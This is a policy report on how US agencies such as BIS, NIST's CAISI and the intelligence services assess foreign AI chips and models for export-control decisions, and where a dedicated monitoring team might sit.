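# Government technical teams that track foreign AI capabilities for export-control decisions

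## What the team would do and how US export controls work

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or technology can be sent to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it briefly applied them to AI models. The officials who run these controls need to know a good deal about foreign technology, and a technical team could help them. Its engineers and analysts would gather data from companies and intelligence agencies, test foreign models and chips as soon as they could get them, and report to the people who decide what to restrict.

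When an American firm applies to sell a chip to a Chinese buyer, the official reviewing the application has to judge what Chinese developers can already do with the chips they have, how much this chip would add, and how soon a Chinese factory could supply an equivalent. If an equivalent is a few months away, refusing the application loses the American firm a sale and achieves very little, but if it is five years away, approval gives up a real advantage. The same questions arise for AI models. Restricting foreign access to an American model that finds security flaws in software makes sense only while foreigners have nothing as good.

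Congress wrote this concern into the policy statement of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, which allows controls only after full consideration of their economic effect. The policy also states that controls by one country alone are generally less effective on items that buyers can easily find elsewhere, and that enforcement needs "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation". The United States is the main example below because it has both large AI export controls and a public programme that tests Chinese models.

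### How the government makes a control

Three US departments restrict exports. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the Treasury enforces sanctions against particular countries and people, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military applications. AI chips fall under Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls.

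BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that exporters follow. The Act covers any commodity, software or technology, and it defines exports broadly. Shipping a chip abroad counts, and so does releasing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California. The Act also covers movements from one foreign country to another and changes of user within a foreign country, so a chip lawfully exported to Malaysia is still subject to the rules if it is then sent to Shenzhen.

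The Commerce Control List describes export-controlled items by their technical properties and gives each entry a classification number. For AI chips, the main property is total processing performance, a measure of speed weighted by the bit length of the numbers the chip processes. A chip above the threshold needs a licence for certain destinations. Setting the threshold is an engineering judgement with financial consequences, because a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just below it and may then avoid the licence requirement.

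Other controls depend on the buyer or the use. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, and as Cremean notes, such controls can apply to American goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary, and in September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed parties. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

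The quickest tool is what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Act lets BIS use one to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a given export. Other firms may learn of the letter only from the press.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue even general rules quickly. An American agency ordinarily publishes a draft, collects comments and then issues a final text. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from that sequence, and the agency cited this exemption in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS often uses an interim final rule, which binds at once and takes comments afterwards. BIS filed the latest large one, on remote use of AI chips, on 16 November 2026; it took effect on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).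 The companies that know the technology best therefore give formal evidence only after the rule binds them, so the government must write the first version from its own knowledge and informal conversations.

The Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which also review licence applications. For "emerging and foundational" technologies, the president must also set up an interagency process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Cremean writes that officials in this process must weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The technical team would study the first and third questions, which concern foreign capability.

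The formal process is a poor guide to who approves or writes a particular control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the other three departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, so a team that briefed only BIS would not have reached the officials who wrote it.

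### Foreign availability

Export-control law has an old name for part of the team's work. Foreign availability is the question whether a controlled item, or an equal of it, can already be had from outside the controlling country. The 2018 Act requires Commerce to keep a process for answering it. The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets four tests, and an item has to pass all of them:

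- The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- The source lies outside US jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable, judged by function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else that bears on the purpose of the control.
- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective. For a country such as China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs.

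If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item passes, Commerce normally lifts the national-security control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the source countries to end the availability, which is an odd requirement when the source is China itself.

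On paper, the regulation already provides for much of what the team would do. Once BIS opens an assessment, it notifies the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, which must give it any relevant information they have. BIS also seeks evidence from industry, foreign governments, classified databases and trade fairs. If a company brought the claim, the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide.

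But the text is out of date. It is still based on the Export Administration Act, most of which the 2018 Act repealed, and its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have belonged to NATO since 2004. The evidence it suggests (manufacturers' catalogues, brochures, photographs, eyewitness accounts) suits machine tools better than software that a developer can replace quickly.

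The four tests also apply differently to chips and models. For chips, the quantity test may decide the result, because a foreign firm can design a respectable chip and still make too few. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, counted by the company behind the chips, with China's Huawei holding a small but growing share. Quantity does not matter for a model that anyone can download, since it can be copied a million times at almost no cost. Quality, however, is harder to judge for models. An engineer can measure a chip's speed, but two models may be equally good at writing code and far apart at finding security flaws in it, and only the second skill may matter for the control.

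### What the controls cover, and what evidence it leaves

Chips are in principle the easiest thing to track, because they are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install. A laboratory that obtains a foreign chip can also run it and take it apart. The problem with American chips is diversion, in which intermediaries pass controlled goods to a prohibited user. American Action Forum attributes continued smuggling mainly to enforcers' inability to track chips at scale.

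Chipmaking tools come from far fewer suppliers. According to the American Action Forum, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 per cent of the value added in that market in 2024. Much of the evidence is therefore in the sales and service records of a few companies, several of them outside the United States. This evidence also bears on future chip production, because a Chinese factory that installs a machine this year will make chips with it later.

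Remote access, which means using controlled chips over a network without possessing them, long fell outside the rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not buy by renting them in a third country. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because no goods reach China in such a deal, the proof has to come from rental contracts, customer identities and usage logs, which data-centre operators hold.

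AI models are the newest target of export controls, and the rules for them are the least settled. A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added some weights to the control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule from May 2025 and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026.

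Between those two dates, on 12 June 2026, Commerce imposed a much broader control through an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or online use of a model as an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreign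 persons worldwide. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

The Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June, but S&P Global describes the reversal as partial.

How a developer releases a model matters as much to an outside tester as the model's design. If the developer keeps the model for private use inside the company, outsiders can't test it and must rely on what people say, what intelligence agencies collect and indirect signs such as chip purchases. With paid online access, anyone with an account can question the model and score its answers, but the developer can read the questions, change the model between tests or close the account. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. A tester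 can then run the same file on their own machines as many times as needed, but export controls can't recall the model once it has been released.

So public tests give the clearest picture of the models that foreign developers have chosen to give away. Those need not be their best.

### Who does the work now

Separate parts of the government already do most of what the team would do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export controls, and the intelligence agencies collect information on foreign AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency, measures AI capabilities through its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and by late 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI.

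The White House confirmed this division in July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives Commerce the enforcement work. Commerce is to start working with intelligence officials on chip controls worldwide, including watching new developments in AI computing and finding the countries through which chips leak. It is also to explore chip features that report location, together with White House offices and industry. Finally, it is to write new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, since the complete machines were already controlled but many of their sub-systems were not.

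CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, for national-security risks. It is also to look for security holes and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and to research and, where appropriate, publish how far models from the People's Republic of China (PRC) follow Communist Party talking points. The evaluations should also cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition", a broader assignment that comes close to describing the team.

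Only one line of the plan is directly relevant to the intelligence agencies. It calls for them to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" together with CAISI, the Department of Energy and two White House offices.

The plan does not connect these tasks. CAISI does not appear in any of its items on export controls, and the items on CAISI's evaluations include no step for using the results in licence decisions or to set new thresholds. The plan also recommends that NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies all recruit leading AI researchers, so they would compete for the same few people.

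The Anthropic letter strained the arrangement. Members of the House committee pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis before acting. Kessler replied that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", then said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, does the assessments. Both statements can be true, but they leave open what CAISI had found by 12 June and how much its findings influenced the decision. The model was also American, and officials could reach its developer. They would have had less information about a foreign model.

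### Four places to put the team

One proposal would put the team at NIST, where CAISI already tests Chinese models and has no licensing decisions of its own to defend. Another would put engineers and intelligence officers inside BIS, alongside the people who write the rules. A third would give the job to the security agencies, on the grounds that the most important evidence is secret. A fourth would create a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a laboratory that a private organization runs for a government sponsor, in the hope that it could hire specialists more freely and handle both company secrets and classified material.

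Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with what data the team could get. If downloads and paid accounts reveal most of what foreign developers can do, NIST needs little that it does not already have, but the case for putting the team in a security agency is stronger if the best foreign models stay private. Another question is how accurately anyone can measure a foreign model, or estimate a foreign chip's performance before it goes on sale. If the margin of error is larger than the gap being measured, the results will not help an official choose a threshold. Wherever the team sits, its findings may not change decisions much if officials settle controls mainly in trade bargaining.

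## The case for NIST, and the limits of a standards mandate

A monitoring team at NIST could build on the work of CAISI, which already tests Chinese models, has testing agreements with five leading American developers, and can call on specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies. Because NIST doesn't regulate anyone, a company can show it an unreleased model without giving evidence directly to a regulator, and officials elsewhere in government have some reason to trust its numbers.

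CAISI's written duties also include assessing foreign AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The duties listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* already included the work on foreign systems that the AI Action Plan repeated a month later. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but the testing continued. Earlier in 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek shook American technology shares, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* had recommended that the new administration keep the institute and make it a permanent part of the plan.

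CAISI has been renamed a second time but has kept its duties. President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and NASA rushed to rework its communications and digital systems in response, as Dinner reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026). CAISI's web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

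### What a testing agreement involves

The Safety Institute announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to a trade-press article reposted on longform.social, it planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized fast innovation over guardrails.

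NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines how an agreement works. The developer gives CAISI a model before public release. CAISI tests it, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. CAISI shares information with the developer, which may then improve the model but is not required to. CAISI can test the model again after release.

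Developers often give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to do the task or has been trained to decline it. Without the safeguards, they can get much closer to measuring ability alone, which is what an export-control official needs to know. Testers can train the refusals out of a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, so they can compare the two kinds of model on roughly equal terms.

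In return, companies get help testing their models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold in *'It feels like early COVID'* that hardly anyone outside government can adequately measure certain risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. A developer can't easily check this itself because most of its staff aren't allowed to read that information.

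Less is known about how CAISI protects a developer's own secrets. The administration disclosed no details of the agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article on the May announcement. General federal law provides some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which limits who can see the work.

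The public doesn't know whether the agreements restrict what CAISI may pass to BIS, which may be the most important term for an export-control team. A developer that lends out a model for safety testing may not expect the results to reach an agency that can cut off its foreign customers. BIS cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no public evidence that the test caused the order. But companies trust CAISI partly because it is separate from the regulator, and the proposed team would exist to inform that regulator. NIST could reduce the conflict by sending BIS only its findings on foreign models, though any comparison with an unreleased American model would still reveal something about the American one.

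### TRAINS and the evaluation record

NIST employs experts in measurement, but judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon takes other kinds of knowledge. CAISI gets some of it through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists its members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. A foreign-model team could use the same group to check its conclusions with people who hold classified information, without recruiting them. NIST may be Commerce's only representative, so BIS may have no seat.

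By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased advanced models. NIST gave no breakdown by country. The number appears in a passage about agreements with American developers, so it is better evidence of CAISI's testing experience than of its knowledge of China.

That practice is still useful for studying Chinese models. The capability gap (how far one country's best models trail another's) depends on both countries' models, and most outsiders see only the American models on sale. If American developers are privately using something much stronger, a comparison of released models will understate their lead. CAISI's testers see some of those private models. They can also develop a test on an American model with its developer's help, then run the same test on a Chinese model they have downloaded.

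They have no such help from Chinese developers. None is among the five, and a pending bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would open voluntary agreements only to organizations not located in a "foreign adversary". CAISI has no arrangement for seeing models that Chinese companies have not released, which are the models an early-warning team would most want to see.

### Standards work and monitoring a rival

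NIST makes a guideline by publishing a draft, taking comments and revising it. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The process is slow so that the companies concerned can help write the standard, which helps because nobody has to follow a voluntary one.

Monitoring a rival is different from developing standards. Chinese developers have no reason to help improve the tests, and they would gain from seeing the questions in advance because they could train their models on them. An official reviewing a licence application needs an answer while the application is still open. Some of the best evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and the government can't release either for public comment.

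CAISI's recent work is good evidence that a standards agency can move quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities the same month. CAISI had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. Neither evaluation had to wait for a public comment period. CAISI also keeps at least one of its tests internal, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

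The standards work can also make the tests better. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluations are sounder when evaluators state the statistical model they used to analyse the results. An official who hears that China is six months behind ought to know whether the evidence fits three months or twelve equally well. An agency that must defend its methods in public has a strong reason to work out how uncertain the estimate is.

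Secrecy is a bigger problem. CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The May agreements do support classified testing, and TRAINS gives CAISI contacts in the NSA, so it can work with some secret material. But it doesn't collect intelligence and would depend on other agencies to share it. Gold reports that some in the administration want to route testing through the NSA instead, while others reply that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

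CAISI is also less neutral than its lack of licensing power suggests. Its mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, so it depends on the goodwill of companies that compete with the Chinese developers it assesses. Those companies stand to benefit commercially when it finds a Chinese model weak or unsafe. This doesn't make such findings wrong, and outsiders can repeat the parts of a test that use a downloadable model and public questions, though they can't check private comparisons this way.

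*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises the broader objection that the market should develop tests instead of the government, and that compulsory tests would slow American developers and might help large companies hold back open-source competitors. This is a reasonable worry about mandatory checks before release, but it has little force against tests of foreign models that are already public, since those tests don't delay American products.

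### What the law allows, and how findings reach BIS

CAISI has no statute of its own. Its duties come from Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan, and a later administration could rewrite them without Congress. NIST's AI work does have a basis in law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support voluntary standards and a framework for managing AI risks, and its general powers cover research and testing. But these powers don't let it order an AI developer, a chip seller or a data-centre operator to hand over information.

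The main proposals in Congress would keep the work voluntary. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would have the centre draw on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" for its general work on secure AI. The centre would also receive reports from independent auditors of American developers.

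NIST's lack of subpoena power matters less for foreign models than for chips and computing power. An American subpoena would have little effect on a developer in Hangzhou, whichever agency sent it. But much of the evidence about chips and computing power is in the sales records and rental logs of companies that American law can reach. NIST would have to ask those companies to share the records voluntarily, or get them from BIS.

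CAISI's formal link to BIS is weak. In the June 2025 statement, Commerce said that CAISI would "regularly collaborate and coordinate" with other parts of the department, including BIS. The statement set no timetable or form of report, and it does not require BIS to consider CAISI's findings before issuing a rule or deciding an application. The duties now listed on CAISI's web page include coordination with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies but do not mention BIS.

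In practice NIST may be better placed than this suggests. NIST and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a one-page instruction requiring a CAISI assessment before every major AI control. A security agency or an outside laboratory would have to coordinate across departments.

The Anthropic case shows that this closeness does not guarantee influence. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to restrict the Mythos and Fable models. Its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, but the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Technical staff became more involved after the order was issued. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Fall held meetings with Anthropic and that Commerce teams led technical discussions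 that also included the NSA and several White House offices. A single rushed decision about an American model is weak evidence of how BIS would treat a routine report on a Chinese one. Still, CAISI is in the same department as BIS and had apparently tested the model, and its work seems to have had little effect on the decision.

### Leadership since April 2026

CAISI's political standing fell during 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the directorship after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarizes a *Washington Post* report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce told The Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction and chose someone else while Burns was still completing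 his entry paperwork and training. The accounts differ on whether he had started the job, but in both the department dropped a specialist in frontier AI within days of bringing him in.

His replacement was Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Commerce removed the May announcement from its website within about a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold's sources say the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. They add that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. Exclusion from those meetings would hurt an export-control team more than the ban on public communication, since its job is to brief other agencies.

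Fall resigned in July after about three months leading CAISI. Commerce told The Daily Signal, in *SCOOP* (2026), that NIST director Arvind Raman would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was still new to running CAISI's parent agency. NIST (2026) had announced his Senate confirmation only two weeks earlier. The resignation came at a bad time, because CAISI compares Chinese and American models, and MeriTalk notes that the administration was then considering sanctions against Chinese firms over alleged distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Commerce does not appear to have named a permanent successor.

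Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about all this to Lutnick on 13 August, in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. He objected to the lack of a permanent director and to reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September:

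- why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why CAISI's documents on the agreements had disappeared, and why it could not publish its assessments;
- how Commerce would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models;
- how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent head;
- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

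In his first question, Khanna treats Fall's departure as a dismissal, based on press reports, but Commerce and most of the coverage described it as a resignation. His complaint about propaganda is a fair oversight concern, though the AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to publish such findings only "as appropriate". The complaint has little to do with export controls, because BIS can't learn from a model's answers about Taiwan how much computing power its developer has or whether the model can break into a network.

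The more relevant question is whether CAISI can keep measuring models without a permanent director, and the record is partly reassuring. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June and took part in the July work on Kimi K3. NIST's list of CAISI's work also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released the day after Khanna's letter. CAISI evidently kept testing Chinese models through the turmoil, so the turmoil damaged its influence more than its output.

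### Staff, money and the bills in Congress

CAISI is tiny for the work it has to do. In August, Gold put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. Transformer puts the funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a federal technology modernization fund, which is lending CAISI $10 million over two years. About a third of the budget is therefore borrowed and temporary. CAISI can't count on NIST, its parent agency, to replace that money, because the White House proposed cutting NIST in its 2027 budget, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026).

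The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and about three times its staff. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may have given them findings that they kept private.

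CAISI's defenders emphasize the quality of its staff more than its size. Transformer says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models, as its head of AI safety. By August, however, Gold was calling him CAISI's former senior technical adviser. In an office of 30, a few such departures could remove much of the expertise on which the case for NIST depends.

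The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why CAISI's size would matter even if it had more authority. The paper comments on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a developer released a frontier model. The developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. A team advising on export controls would have a similar problem, because BIS can act by letter within days and an assessment that arrives afterwards can only help correct any mistake.

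The most advanced bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to none. It would establish the unit in law at NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which restores its old initials. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the proposed funding as $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill would only authorize this money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

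Part of the difficulty was a House rule that, according to Transformer, keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, went further than Obernolte in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* and suggested that funding should perhaps be higher than even the amendments proposed. The centre has strong support on the Science Committee, but so far the bill would provide only about $5 million a year more than CAISI has now. The section creating the centre would also expire five years after enactment, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation.

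Obernolte and Trahan's larger draft comes closer to creating the monitoring team. It would require the director to evaluate systems from foreign competitors, study how those competitors adopt AI, and compare their progress with America's "toward key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". These duties would make tracking foreign progress a continuing legal obligation, whereas CAISI's public work so far has mostly followed the release of individual models. The draft would also give the centre $100 million, according to Transformer. Transformer judged that a provision overriding state AI laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

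Outside Congress, Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* against both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their national security risks. Under such a policy, officials would need a reliable tester before they could decide what to restrict, and CAISI is the obvious civilian candidate. CAISI would have to do more than it does now, such as retesting models after updates and checking claims about models it cannot download.

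A statute would protect CAISI from being abolished or reassigned on a secretary's order, and might help it recruit people who want job security. It would not require the White House to consult CAISI. Congress could partly address this by requiring BIS to obtain a CAISI assessment before it restricts an AI model, or soon afterwards in an emergency, and to explain any disagreement in writing. The provisions described above would strengthen the testing but let officials choose whether to consult CAISI.

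Some lawmakers doubt that CAISI should stay at NIST. H.R. 9363 would commission a study of moving it to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department, and Transformer's sources say that members have also discussed moving it to Energy, Defense or State. The lawmakers are concerned that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety assessments, and just as easily with findings that would reduce American companies' sales. Most of the case for NIST rests on CAISI's staff and agreements, which Congress could in principle move. CAISI's distance from any regulator would be harder to preserve, and companies might ask for new terms if the office that tests their models were placed with the one that licenses their exports.

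## The case for the export-control agency with intelligence officers inside it

A team inside BIS would lack the distance from a regulator that makes companies comfortable with CAISI, but its engineers would work beside the officials who write the rules and decide license applications.

Chung (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, published in September 2025. Chung, a former intelligence officer and a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has plenty of rules but enforces them slowly, usually by investigating after the chips have gone. Chung would replace this approach with a strategy of "monitor, verify, and prevent".

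### The proposal

Chung says intelligence now reaches BIS through one-off reports, emails and phone calls. BIS has an Information Triage Unit that reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but Chung considers it underused and short of resources. The proposal would seat analysts and technical specialists from the CIA, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, next to BIS's legal and technical staff. Treasury's financial-intelligence office could send people too. Together they could map smuggling routes and shell companies and keep the map current, which BIS can't do alone.

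Chung suggests a group of about ten officers on loan and says agency heads could arrange this by written agreement, without new legislation or money. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend secure rooms and computers until Congress paid for permanent ones.

Verification means checking that chips stay with approved buyers after the sale, including in the large data centres being built in the Gulf states. Prevention means restricting suspicious buyers sooner. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign firms whose legitimacy it can't confirm, but the list relies on exporters to collect statements from their customers, and smugglers will sign false ones. With a steady supply of intelligence, BIS could list a front company before its first shipment arrived. Chung also proposes having the officers work out how a Chinese buyer might evade the controls and using their findings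 to draft rules.

Most of this concerns where American chips go. Judging how good Chinese chips and models are takes different skills, and Chung leaves much of that work to CAISI. The proposal is also unclear about where the staff would sit. Chung writes of placing officers inside BIS, but suggests housing the AI group in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, a Department of Homeland Security office that mainly keeps different agencies' investigations from interfering with each other.

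### Why closeness to the decision matters

BIS's staff know which facts an export-control decision depends on, because they wrote the rule and have the license application in front of them. An engineer at an outside laboratory might spend weeks showing that a Chinese chip trains language models a fifth more slowly than an American one. But the rule is based on total processing performance, and the decision on the pending application depends on how many chips the Chinese firm can deliver by spring.

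BIS can also use export license applications as evidence. It processed 30,500 of them in 2025, according to a July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. If exporters keep applying to ship one kind of machine part to Chinese factories, those factories probably can't get it at home. Unlike NIST, BIS can also demand records from exporters.

Outsiders have trouble seeing these files, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified one. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website that only a few of the reviewers can open. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start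 the formal dispute process, in which BIS has to share more of the file. These departments have the authority to review any application, so a laboratory without that authority would probably see even less.

BIS can also drop what outsiders recommend. Defense officials said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences, even though the agencies had agreed on those conditions in the dispute process. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. The Defense officials learned of the removals only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. A team inside BIS would have a better chance of noticing such removals in time, but the episode also gives the other departments a reason to object to a team that BIS alone controls.

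### What BIS has now

On paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has much of the team. Its *Office of Technology Evaluation (OTE)* describes an office that assesses foreign technology from trade data and "all-source intelligence", meaning intelligence from every kind of collection. Separate divisions study export and licence records, emerging technologies, and foreign availability. If Chung is right, BIS lacks a steady flow of intelligence and people who can ask for more.

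The office also runs six committees of outside advisers. Their industry members come from firms whose products the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls or may control, and each committee meets about four times a year, according to the bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. Congress Docket's *Export control technical advisory committees* describes a bill in Congress that would write eight such committees into law, including one for computing technologies such as chips and AI.

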